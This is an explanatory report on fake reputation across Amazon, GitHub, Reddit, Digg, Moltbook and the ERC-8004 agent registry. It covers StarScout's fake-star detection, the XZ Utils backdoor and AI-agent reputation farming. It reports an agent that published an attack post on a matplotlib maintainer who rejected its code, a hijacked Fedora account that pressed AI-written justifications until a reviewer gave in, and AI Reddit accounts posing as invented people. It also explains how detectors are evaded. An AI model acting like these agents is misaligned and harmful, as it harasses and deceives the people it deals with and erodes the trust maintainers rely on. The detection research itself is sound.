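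Larger cases, only partly about reviews, followed in the autumn of 2026. Newsroom America reported that in October a federal court halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accused of using deceptive reviews and making false promises to victims of sexual blackmail. In November the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that it had suppressed negative reviews, broken shipping promises and misled customers in other ways. That money compensates customers, so it doesn't show how large a fine for fake reviews would be.

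Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews on its site, according to *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project. The Bureau has made no finding against the company. Amazon's incentives are mixed. It earns money from each refunded purchase and would lose sales if it banned the shopper or the product, but it also loses if customers stop trusting its star ratings.

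Osborne proposes legal duties for both the sites that host reviews and the social networks where sellers buy them. Review sites would have to look for fraud, report it and impose harsher penalties, such as bans, lower search rankings and warnings to customers. Social networks would have to block more search terms and check their advertisers more carefully.

The advertising checks look more promising than the search bans. Oak and Shafiq found that brokers already avoided keyword filters by putting symbols inside words such as "review". But 75% of the shoppers they surveyed had discovered the trade through targeted advertisements on Facebook, and Facebook has a record of who paid for those.

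## GitHub: bought stars and an AI agent that earned its record

GitHub is the main site where programmers share software and work on it together. Each project has a repository, which holds its code and the history of every change. Users can star a repository to show appreciation or to find it again later, and anybody can see the total. Starring is free and takes one click, whereas an Amazon shopper in the refund trade has to buy the product before reviewing it.

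Programmers look at the number of stars when they choose software, and some investors use it to judge start-ups. Earlier research had found only a moderate link between stars and actual use, according to He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*. (This is Hao He, not the He who studied Amazon reviews.)

People on GitHub also build a less visible kind of reputation. Anyone can propose a change to a project by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers, who have the right to change its code, then merge the proposal or close it. If somebody keeps sending good changes, the maintainers may give that person the same rights. They decide by judging the person's past work themselves, not by using a score.

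### How StarScout finds bought stars

Merchants usually sell stars in batches of 50 or 100. Some users swap stars through exchanges, and some projects offer gifts to people who star them. GitHub forbids all three practices, and He and colleagues count the resulting stars as fake.

Their tool, StarScout, searches public records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. It looks for accounts whose only recorded activity is starring one repository and taking at most one other action there on the same day. This pattern fits both a merchant's throwaway account and the account of a newcomer who lost interest in GitHub, so StarScout ignores these stars unless a repository has at least 50 of them.

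It also looks for lockstep behaviour. A set of accounts U and a set of repositories R meet the test if

|U| ≥ n and |R| ≥ m, and every repository in R got at least ρn stars from accounts in U within a period of length Δt

The researchers set n to 50, m to 10, ρ to 0.5 and Δt to 30 days. A group therefore had to include at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and each repository had to get at least 25 stars from those accounts within 30 days. A merchant who used the same 60 accounts to deliver 50 stars to each of 12 customers in a week would easily meet the test.

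Checking every combination would take too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook used against fake Likes. CopyCatch starts from a few repositories, adjusts the time window and searches for the largest group that fits. It is fast but can miss groups.

Fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal, and those projects have done nothing wrong. StarScout therefore keeps a repository only if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 suspect stars and they made up more than half of that month's stars. Suspect stars must also exceed 10% of the repository's all-time total. This step reduced the results from about 6 million suspect stars in 26,254 repositories to 3.81 million in 18,617 repositories. The remaining suspect stars came from about 301,000 accounts.

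A merchant could avoid these tests by delivering stars slowly. Fifty stars spread evenly over three months would be about 17 every 30 days, too few for either the lockstep test or the monthly one. But many customers can't wait that long. Of the repositories StarScout kept, 84% were active for less than ten days.

### How often StarScout is right

The researchers measured recall on the Stargazer Ghost Network, a malware campaign that others had already exposed. StarScout found 81% of the campaign's 847 repositories and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. That is a good result for a large campaign whose operators reused their accounts, but it is weaker evidence that StarScout would detect a start-up that gets 200 stars from real programmers through an exchange.

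Precision was harder to measure. The researchers didn't want to give merchants money by buying stars for a test repository, so they checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90% of the repositories had gone, compared with 5% of a random sample that also had at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%.

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but as evidence they have the same weakness as the cancelled votes on Stack Overflow. GitHub may have deleted a repository because it contained malware, without considering whether its stars were fake. The test is also least informative about the 1,783 flagged repositories that were still online, whose owners a false accusation could hurt most.

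He and colleagues warn that StarScout may flag innocent repositories. Even if it were right about 99% of the repositories it flagged, about 180 would be innocent. If all of those were still online, they would make up one in ten of the flagged repositories that remain. The researchers name a repository only if it is obviously malicious. They write that StarScout's evidence alone doesn't justify punishing anyone, which would usually require private information such as internet addresses.

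Suppose 80 students on a programming course open GitHub accounts, star their lecturer's repository so they can find it again, and never use the site after that day. If few other people have starred the repository, StarScout would flag it even though nobody bought the stars.

### What the stars promoted

The researchers couldn't see inside most of the deleted repositories, so they studied the names. Many contained words such as "crack" and "adobe", which suggest pirated software. Others advertised cryptocurrency bots or cheats for games such as Roblox. The researchers infer that most were malware disguised as free programs. The names alone don't prove this, and GitHub may have removed some of the repositories for breaching copyright. But similar repositories that were still online did contain malware. One had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect. Its description suggested a blockchain application,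 but its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it.

The surviving repositories were more mixed. The researchers read a random sample of 299 that had no published software package and had never reached GitHub's Trending page. They classified 31% as spam or phishing, 20% as tutorials or demonstrations and 15% as AI projects. Many of the AI projects in the wider collection came from start-ups or accompanied academic papers.

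Suspected campaigns were most common in July 2024, when they involved one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month. Few campaigns reached a large audience. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns appeared in the available records of GitHub's Trending page, although those records cover just five programming languages. Another 229 had links to published packages, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them.

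One of the researchers worked at Socket, which sells tools for checking software components and has built the detector into its product. The detector produced alerts for 283 of about two million lists of components from customers' software, so a few companies were using packages with a history of suspect stars.

### Whether bought stars attract real ones

Some projects buy stars in the hope that a high number will attract real users. To test whether this works, the researchers used a regression model that predicts a repository's real stars each month from its real and suspect stars in earlier months. The model uses logarithms, so its results describe percentage changes. The table shows the predicted change in real stars when one kind of star doubles and everything else stays the same.

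| What doubles | Real stars one month later | Two months later | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stars | about 29% more | about 11% more | about 7% more |
| Suspect stars | about 5% more | about 2% more | about 3% fewer |

Bought stars therefore seem to bring a project a little more attention for two months and then slightly reduce it. The study can't show that they cause either effect. As He and colleagues point out, an inexperienced and short-sighted maintainer might buy stars and also run a project that people soon lose interest in.

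The result gives honest developers a reason not to buy stars, but it won't discourage everybody. Someone running a phishing repository may need only a few victims in its first week, and a founder who wants to impress an investor may not care whether other programmers notice the project.

### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

StarScout detects bought stars by looking for accounts that act together, but someone who builds a reputation by writing good code doesn't need other accounts. The best-known attack that used a reputation earned this way took more than two years, and Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs it from public records.

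XZ Utils is a set of file-compression programs that many Linux systems depend on. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent a small, harmless change to the project's mailing list. More followed, and Cox judges that they seem fine even in hindsight. But Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, quotes a report that the account, under the username JiaT75, replaced a function in another project with a less secure one in 2021, and that nobody noticed at the time.

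In April 2022, someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's changes, although Collin had already accepted four. Another person, Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin replied that mental health problems had limited the time available for the project and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar and Ens kept pressing for a new maintainer.

By the end of 2022, 14 months after the first message, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly. In March 2023, Jia Tan published a release for the first time and arranged to receive XZ Utils bug reports from Google's automatic testing service.

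The attack began in February 2024, when Jia Tan hid malicious code in two new test files. The project kept compressed files like these, some deliberately damaged, to test whether its software handled them correctly. A script in the official release package extracted the malicious code when a Linux distributor built the software. The script wasn't in the public repository, so anyone who reviewed only the repository would have missed it.

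The target was SSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH doesn't use XZ Utils itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux had modified SSH in a way that made it load part of XZ Utils. On those systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in. New accounts with no other presence online then urged Debian to adopt the latest release of XZ Utils.

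Andres Freund, a programmer who was not a security researcher, found the backdoor because it made SSH slow. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds took 0.8, and a tool that checks programs for memory errors also reported problems. Freund first suspected somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, then traced the fault to XZ Utils itself. He warned other developers on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). By then the bad releases were at most five weeks old and had mainly reached test versions of Linux.

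Jia Tan's record played no part in the discovery. Many of the email addresses behind the accounts that supported Jia Tan had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. But people noticed this only after the attack, and strangers often write to software mailing lists. Two or three accounts are also far fewer than the 50 that StarScout needs. The operator may not have needed these accounts, since Collin was already talking about a bigger role for Jia Tan in May 2022, before most of the pressure.

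Collin had reviewed Jia Tan's early work and found it useful, so Jia Tan had earned most of his reputation, even if sockpuppets helped turn it into maintainer rights. Better checks on votes or stars wouldn't have stopped the attack. The available defence was to keep reviewing a trusted colleague's work as carefully as a stranger's, including the files people rarely read, though that is a lot to ask of one unpaid maintainer.

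### An agent with 103 pull requests

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, a developer at Socket, received an email about PouchDB, a database that Lawson maintains. The sender used the name Kai Gritun, said it was an autonomous AI agent and offered to work on the project's open problems. As evidence of its ability, it cited at least six merged pull requests on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running AI agents.

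According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), Socket found that the GitHub account was created on 1 February. Within about two weeks, it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and 22 projects had accepted its changes. Some of those projects were widely used, including a development kit from the internet company Cloudflare. The account's profile didn't disclose that it belonged to an AI agent, so maintainers who hadn't received the email may not have known. Kai Gritun also advertised paid help with setting up and managing OpenClaw.

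Socket called this "reputation farming", meaning activity designed to make an account look trustworthy. But the changes had passed human review, and Socket didn't find them malicious. Nobody has established what the agent's human operator told it to do. The operator may have asked for a record that would attract customers, or may have given it a general instruction to contribute to important projects. Sending the email could have been the operator's idea or the agent's. The case shows that an agent can earn a public record and use it to ask for more work, but not that an agent would decide to do so without being told.

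The evidence doesn't establish Socket's claim that an agent could now build trust like Jia Tan's in far less time. Kai Gritun had 23 changes in 22 projects, while Jia Tan concentrated on one project for over a year before getting the right to change its code. One good change might get a maintainer to read the next one more favourably, but sharing in running the project takes much more trust. Socket also sells protection against attacks on software, so it benefits when people worry about them.

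The more serious concern is that an agent can work on many projects in parallel. A person who wanted to become a trusted contributor to 20 projects would need to learn 20 codebases and keep up with 20 groups of maintainers. An agent could do this for two years at little cost, and would need the maintainers of only one project to trust it. Its operator wouldn't need a voting ring, because independent maintainers would have judged each change.

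Kai Gritun left one trace, a pace of about seven pull requests a day, which an agent could easily slow. The pace suggests automation, but it doesn't show whether the operator wants to sell consulting, improve free software or eventually plant a backdoor.

Another agent publicly attacked a maintainer that month after he rejected its code. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because matplotlib requires human involvement in new code and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a 1,100-word post attacking him, and about a quarter of the online comments he saw took its side. The operator later came forward anonymously and claimed to have told the agent to fix bugs, write a blog and answer messages by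 itself, but denied ordering or reading the attack. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without such an order, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person had only pretended to be an AI. The operator's account can't be verified, but even if the agent acted without an order, the operator bears some responsibility because the agent's instructions included "Don't stand down".

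### An old account with a new user

An attacker can take over an account with an established record instead of building one. In May 2026, Adam Williamson, who tests software for the Linux distribution Fedora, noticed strange activity from contributor Nathan Giovannini's account. What seemed to be an AI agent was assigning bugs to the account, closing others with plausible but unhelpful comments and sending code to several projects.

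Some of that code got into Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. One change was meant to fix a failed installation but was unrelated to the fault. Williamson said that when a maintainer objected, the account replied with one AI-written justification after another until the maintainer gave in. The Anaconda team later reversed the change, but two related ones had already gone out in a release, according to Borisov's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*.

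Giovannini told Williamson that somebody had stolen the account's credentials. Williamson doubted some of the later messages because they didn't sound like Giovannini and referred to an hour-old GitHub account. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) reports that the account's history in Fedora's bug tracker went back to at least 2016 and that its activity had looked legitimate until April 2026. Nobody knew whether a person, an agent or both were using it, or why. Williamson found nothing outright malicious.

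The record was genuine, so checking the account's age or past work would have made the agent look more trustworthy. Williamson caught it because its work was poor and it broke Fedora's customs, for example by closing bugs before users had received a fix. A more capable agent might have made neither mistake. Its change in behaviour in April would still have been a clue, but only to someone who compared the account's recent activity with its earlier activity.

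### New rules for contributions

Most maintainers worry less about a patient attacker than about how much they have to read. An agent can write a pull request in seconds, but a person still has to review it. The number of pull requests merged on GitHub each month rose from about 25 million in January 2023 to more than 90 million by June 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

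Some projects have responded by removing rewards or limiting who can contribute. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports because they were receiving so many AI-written ones, each of which took hours to check. The Ghostty project moved towards accepting code only from people it had invited. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* gives both examples and describes Vouch, a system by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto in which newcomers need trusted maintainers to vouch for them before they can take part.

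Vouch avoids part of the problem that Douceur identified, because an operator can't use a few new accounts to vouch for hundreds more. But the maintainers still need a reason to vouch for a stranger, and the obvious one is good past work, so Collin would probably have vouched for Jia Tan.

AutoGPT, a project that builds AI agents, accepts code from agents but requires a completed template, a plan for testing the change and automatic tests that cover enough of the code. Nicholas Tindle, one of its engineers, says that agents follow the template so reliably that a contributor who ignores it is probably a person. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, Tindle reports that the project's pull requests now almost always work, but many add things the project doesn't want.

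AutoGPT also requires contributors to sign a legal agreement through a browser, which Tindle treats as a way to detect humans because agents were bad at this step. This may stop working as agents keep getting better at using browsers. Even while it works, it only shows that a person was willing to sign, and whoever ran the Jia Tan account could have signed one too.

In February 2026, GitHub itself began letting projects turn off pull requests or restrict them to approved collaborators. In June it let them limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, and then restrict who can report problems, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors from the pull request limit.

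These limits help a project that gets ten poor pull requests from one account, but they would hardly have affected Kai Gritun, which opened an average of just over one per repository. GitHub acknowledged in June that limits within each repository don't address accounts that spread their work across hundreds of repositories, and said it was exploring controls that would address them.

The restrictions can also shut out honest beginners, much as the "dues" in Friedman and Resnick's model burden honest newcomers. To reduce the work of choosing whom to exempt, GitHub planned to let projects lift the limit automatically for people who had an older account, belonged to an organisation or had previously had a pull request merged. But Kai Gritun had changes merged in 22 projects, and the account that caused the trouble at Fedora had a history of about ten years.

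## Digg, Reddit and Moltbook: votes and comments from AI-run accounts

Social voting sites rely on votes to decide what readers see, so they have fewer safeguards against untrustworthy accounts than a GitHub maintainer, who can still read the code an account submits. Digg, one of the oldest of these sites, reopened in January 2026 and closed two months later. Its chief executive put much of the blame on AI-run accounts.

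### Why Digg closed

Kevin Rose started Digg in 2004 as a site where members submitted and voted on links. It once drew about 40 million visitors a month, according to *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (Singh, 2026). Rose bought it back with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of its old rival Reddit, and they planned a revival that would use AI.

Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, announced the site's closure on 13 March in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). As soon as the site opened, spammers pointed out that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so a link there could help a website rise in search results. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts, using its own and outside vendors' tools, but this wasn't enough. Mezzell wrote that a community platform loses its foundation when people can't trust that its votes and comments are real.

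Mezzell's second reason was that people were loyal to the communities they already had and few would move. Digg said in a post on X, quoted by the Daily Dot, that it cut jobs because it hadn't found "the right product-market fit", meaning a product that enough people wanted.

The company is the only source for the scale of its bot problem. Mezzell didn't say how many genuine members Digg had, what share of the votes were fake, how many bans were mistakes, or how the company distinguished AI agents from simple scripts. A company laying off its staff may also prefer to blame a problem that would have hurt any company. Still, the motive Mezzell described is plausible, and a spammer seeking higher Google rankings wouldn't care whether Digg had many readers.

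The two reasons probably reinforced each other. Fifty fake votes make little difference on a site where a popular link gets 5,000 votes, but they can determine what everyone sees on a site where a popular link gets 40. A site with few members is therefore easier to rig, and a rigged site gives people less reason to join. Digg also couldn't treat new accounts with suspicion, as Hacker News does, because almost every account is new just after a relaunch.

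Digg came back in May 2026 as a site that collects news about AI, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Digg published little about the accounts it banned, but the people behind a small set of AI-run accounts on Reddit wrote down what they did.

The Reddit community r/ChangeMyView has almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". As elsewhere on Reddit, readers' votes on a comment also count towards its author's karma.

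Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView without telling them. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

1. A language model removed any post that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received guesses about its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.
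3. The models drafted 16 replies, and another model chose the best through a knockout tournament.
4. An account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes, usually about 15. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

This was a case of people directing AI. The models wrote the arguments, but the researchers chose the community, the goal and the schedule.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They also earned more than 10,000 karma, or roughly six points per comment. The draft mentions no votes between the accounts, and they wouldn't have needed any because ordinary readers liked their comments.

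The reputation is hard to call manufactured, because independent people had judged real arguments. But some of those arguments relied on invented personal experiences. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers who upvoted such comments were partly trusting a made-up story.

The draft reports that 18% of the personalised replies won a delta, compared with 17% of those based only on the post, 9% of those from the specially trained model and 3% of human comments. Personalising the replies therefore made almost no difference. The comparison with people favours the AI, because each of its replies had beaten 15 others, while the human figure covers whatever people wrote. The researchers also excluded every post that somebody later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. If the deleted discussions produced fewer deltas, the reported rates are too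 high.

### What Reddit caught and what readers missed

According to the draft, no reader voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments. This agrees with the experiment by Meng and colleagues, in which people could not tell generated product reviews from real ones.

Reddit's own systems did better. They shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts within two weeks, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). A shadow-banned account can still read the forum and post, but nobody else sees its posts. The other 13 accounts stayed active for months.

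Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, later said that the company had been able "to detect many of these fake accounts", as quoted in Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. But he said Reddit had not known about the experiment until it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit seems to have caught the 21 accounts without realizing that the same operator ran 13 more. Investigators on Wikipedia, by contrast, look for an operator's other accounts once they find one.

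Nobody has explained what exposed the 21 accounts or why the other 13 survived. An operator could make up for such losses by opening more accounts. If 13 out of 34 survive, they would have to open about 260 to end up with 100.

The 13 surviving accounts didn't post enough to attract attention. According to Ho, the researchers said the accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day. This must be the combined total, because 1,783 comments over four months comes to about 15 a day, or roughly one per account. The whole community averaged 7,000 a day.

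The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it, which an operator with worse intentions would not have done. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of 1,532 of the comments, reports that the researchers wrote to the community's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and that the moderators told members on 26 April.

### The ethical objections

The community's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. No member had agreed to take part in an experiment or to have a model guess their ethnicity and politics. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who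 directs a research lab at Cornell University, worried that people might stop debating in the community if they suspected they were talking to machines.

The researchers replied that the study would not have worked if people had known about it, and that malicious operators would not ask for consent either. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It first said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the findings were important and the risks were minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish, and Reddit threatened legal action.

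The need for secrecy explains why the researchers didn't announce themselves, but not why an account had to pose as a rape victim. Persuasion could also be studied less intrusively. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the community's discussions, without posting anything. But that method can't show whether an account would gain karma or escape detection on the live site, and the findings on those two questions are the most useful here.

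### A site where every account is automated

Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Every account is supposed to belong to an AI agent. People take part by telling their agents what to do, and the agents then post, comment and vote. The agents often run on OpenClaw, the same program used to run the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer.

Researchers have tried to count how many of these accounts are sockpuppets, which they call puppets. Yunbei Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied the site's first nine days and found signs of coordination in 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%). Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) classified 115,232 of 174,458 agents (66.1%) as puppets in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, using data from January to March.

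Each group of researchers used four signals, and an agent needed to show only one of them.

| Study | Signal | What counted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Duplicate text | Identical posts or comments under different names | 4,300 texts |
| | Shared hours | Two agents active in mostly the same ten-minute periods | 160 pairs |
| | Similar names | The same name followed by different numbers | 301 groups |
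| | Self-reply | An agent comments on its own post | 1,183 agents |
| Lu and colleagues | Bursts | At least three posts in a row, each less than a second after the last | 98,504 agents |
| | Duplicate text | Over 80% similarity between posts, including posts by one agent | 80,960 agents |
| | Volume | More than 847 posts in three months | 410 agents |
| | Synchrony | More than ten agents in one thread within five seconds | 27 agents |

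### Why the two counts differ

Most of the gap arises because the two studies' signals measure different things. Three of the four signals that Zhang and colleagues used compare different accounts. In the later study, only the synchrony signal has to involve several accounts, and it flagged 27 agents, about one in 6,500. Nearly all of the 66.1% comes from agents that posted in bursts or repeated similar text, which an agent can do without any connection to another account.

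Lu and colleagues argue that a person could not physically be involved in each of three posts made within about two seconds. Such rapid posting is a reasonable test for automation and might expose a bot on Reddit, but by itself it is almost no evidence of common control on Moltbook, where everyone already knows that the accounts are automated. An agent told to answer three comments may write all three replies and send them at once. If two strangers' agents both did this, they would count as two puppets.

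A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. Requiring two signals lowered the share to 37.0%, but almost all of those agents must have shown both bursts and repeated text, since the other two signals flagged so few. One badly written program could easily produce both. Requiring three signals left only 32 agents.

Lu and colleagues inspected 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged that 94% were flagged correctly. They had no independent record of who owned the accounts, so this mostly shows that the accounts also looked automated or repetitive to a person. They call 66.1% a lower bound because the method would miss bots that paraphrase. It may be a lower bound on repetitive automation, but not on accounts that share an operator. The count was a side issue in their study, which mainly asked whether discussions on Moltbook work like human ones and needed to check that bots weren't distorting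 the answer.

The earlier figure is also flawed because it counts 1,183 agents that replied to themselves, which isn't coordination with anybody. If those agents showed no other signal, leaving them out would reduce the total to 2,551 agents, or 9.4%.

Duplicate text can also be misleading evidence that one operator runs many accounts. In the largest operation that Zhang and colleagues describe, 136 accounts posted the same line of code a total of 2,411 times. The line was an instruction to create units of a cryptocurrency token called CLAW. Anyone who wanted the token would presumably have had to post the same instruction, so the accounts may have belonged to 136 different people. A group of 141 accounts, each named "coalition_node_" followed by a number, is much better evidence of a single operator.

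For shared hours, the researchers divided the number of ten-minute periods in which both agents posted by the number in which at least one did:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of periods in which each agent posted, and J above 0.5 counted as a signal. In the most similar pair, at least one agent posted in 64 periods and both posted in 61 of them, so J was 0.95. Nine days contain 1,296 periods. If each agent had posted in about 62 of them at random, they would have shared about three, and J would have been about 0.02. These two agents almost certainly ran on the same schedule.

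However, the test fails for agents that post almost constantly. Two unrelated agents that each post in 90% of all periods would overlap in 81% of them by chance, which gives a J of 0.82. Agents are also more likely to be active at the same time if their owners live in the same time zone. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours.

The studies also cover different periods. An agent had nine days to trigger a signal in one and up to three months in the other, and the number of active agents grew more than sixfold between the studies. Nobody has applied both sets of signals to the same data, so it is unknown how much of the gap these differences explain. The 13.7% is closer to an estimate of coordination, but neither figure is a good estimate of how many accounts share an operator.

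### Four accounts and a third of the comments

The share of accounts that are puppets may matter less than how active they are. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that four accounts wrote 131,399 of 405,707 comments, or 32.4%. They commented in quick succession, as if one operator were going through a list of posts with each account in turn.

Each of these accounts, however, varied its wording more than other accounts did. On a scale where a higher number means more similar text, comments by the same account averaged 0.157, compared with 0.258 for other accounts. The paper's explanation is that a bot farm gave its language models varied instructions. That seems likely, and it means varied wording is now weak evidence that accounts are independent. The order in which the accounts acted was more informative than what they wrote.

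Three of these accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in the data that Zhang and colleagues used. The four posts scored between 585,886 and 730,718, although the data contained only about 27,000 agents. These scores are hard to believe, but not strictly impossible, because more accounts had registered than appeared in the data. Another agent had published a flaw in the voting system, along with code to exploit it by sending 50 vote requests at once. A site with this kind of flaw checks whether an account has already voted, but several requests can pass the check before the site records the first vote. Nobody has shown that exploiting the flaw produced the four scores.

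Zhang and colleagues report that posts that tried to manipulate other agents scored an average of 309, six times the average of 51 for normal posts, and conclude that the site rewards attacks. But the four highest-scoring posts were all manipulative. Even if all 15,915 manipulative posts and comments in the study had been posts, those four would have supplied 56% of the group's combined score. Agents may have liked manipulative posts much less than the averages suggest.

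### What MoltGraph adds

Both puppet counts classify accounts as suspicious or not, but neither shows whether coordination made a post more visible. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides data that could help answer this. Its interaction graph covers 30 days and links 11,874 agents to 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments, with the time of each action. The dataset also includes records, taken about twice a day, of which posts appeared in Moltbook's feeds, and it identifies the X account each agent's owner had linked to the agent.

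A coordinated episode here means at least five agents acting on the same item within ten minutes. Posts with such an episode received 506% more comments and votes in their first five days than similar posts without one, and appeared 243% more often in the recorded feeds.

This doesn't show that coordination works, because a post that many agents like will attract five of them quickly without any plan, especially on a site where the median time to a first comment is 16 seconds. The burst itself also counts towards the first five days' activity. Mukherjee and colleagues call the result an association and point out that coordination can be harmless. They tried five other definitions of an episode, and all gave smaller but still large differences.

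The visibility figure is also inconsistent with the paper's other counts. The paper reports that 87% of the 5,479 coordinated posts, or about 4,767, appeared in at least one recorded feed, but the 31 recordings contain only 3,100 entries in total.

The links to X accounts are potentially the most useful part of the dataset, because they are evidence of ownership rather than behaviour. The X account of Moltbook's creator was linked to 2,328 agents, while no other was linked to more than four. The researchers explain that the creator made many agents to test and maintain the site. When they excluded activity connected with the site's own accounts, the number of coordinated posts fell from 5,479 to 2,375. A detector that ignored ownership would therefore have mistaken much of the site's own activity for collusion among its members. However, the links won't expose an operator who opens a separate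 X account for each agent.

MoltGraph is less useful for finding voting rings. It was designed to record which agent upvoted what, and when, but the published totals imply that it contains almost no such records. The posts and comments alone would account for 158,965 links between agents and content, and the dataset contains 158,924. The episodes must therefore consist almost entirely of comments. As on Stack Overflow, outsiders have to look for voting rings without data on who voted for what.

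## ERC-8004: a public rating registry for AI agents

ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents, publishes every rating along with the account that gave it, whereas researchers have almost no voting records for Moltbook. Outsiders can therefore study ERC-8004's reviewers closely, though they can't see who controls each account.

A travel-booking agent might want to pay an unfamiliar agent a few cents to check visa rules. Existing standards let the two exchange messages, but the first also needs a way to check whether the second usually does the work. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a shared record of agents' past conduct, for jobs ranging from ordering a pizza to diagnosing an illness. Singh (2026), in a guide for developers, says the proposers came from the Ethereum Foundation, Google, Coinbase and the cryptocurrency wallet company MetaMask. *AgentValve* (2026) reports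 that the registry has run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026.

### Identity, feedback and validation

ERC-8004 keeps its records on blockchains, which are public ledgers maintained by many computers so that no single company can quietly change an entry. People and programs add entries through wallets, which anybody can create without giving a name. Each entry requires a small fee called gas.

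The standard describes three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that should describe what the agent does and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry lets a wallet rate an agent by posting a number. The reviewer can add labels and a link to a longer explanation.
- The validation registry lets an agent ask an independent party to check its work, for example by running the same job again.

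Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no validation registry on any main network during their study, so strangers had to rely mostly on the ratings.

An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required reviewers to get the agent's signed permission and give a score from 0 to 100. According to the draft, operators could still inflate scores with Sybil attacks. In the standard's public discussion thread, one contributor argued for dropping the permission requirement because it discouraged feedback without stopping fake reviews. The version in use requires neither permission nor a score in that range.

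The registry rejects ratings of an agent from wallets registered to the agent's owner or operators, but an owner can open another wallet and rate the agent from there. In a tutorial, the blockchain company Quicknode tells developers to "connect a different wallet" if the registry rejects a rating for this reason.

### Identities that change hands

Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the ratings stay attached to it. A buyer can then connect the existing identity and its ratings to completely different software. De Rossi and colleagues listed transferable tokens only as a possible future feature, but the later draft adopted them.

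A buyer who keeps an agent's software unchanged may still not get the same results. One developer in the discussion thread imagined buying a trading agent with a perfect rating and a 200% profit, then losing 20% when the market fell.

The explorer RNWY's page *Agent8* lists an identity with about 1,200 reviews that has changed wallets six times. An owner may move a token between their own wallets, so the changes don't show that anybody sold it. But customers can't tell from the reviews who runs the agent now. The Fedora account with ten years of history had the same problem after somebody else began using it.

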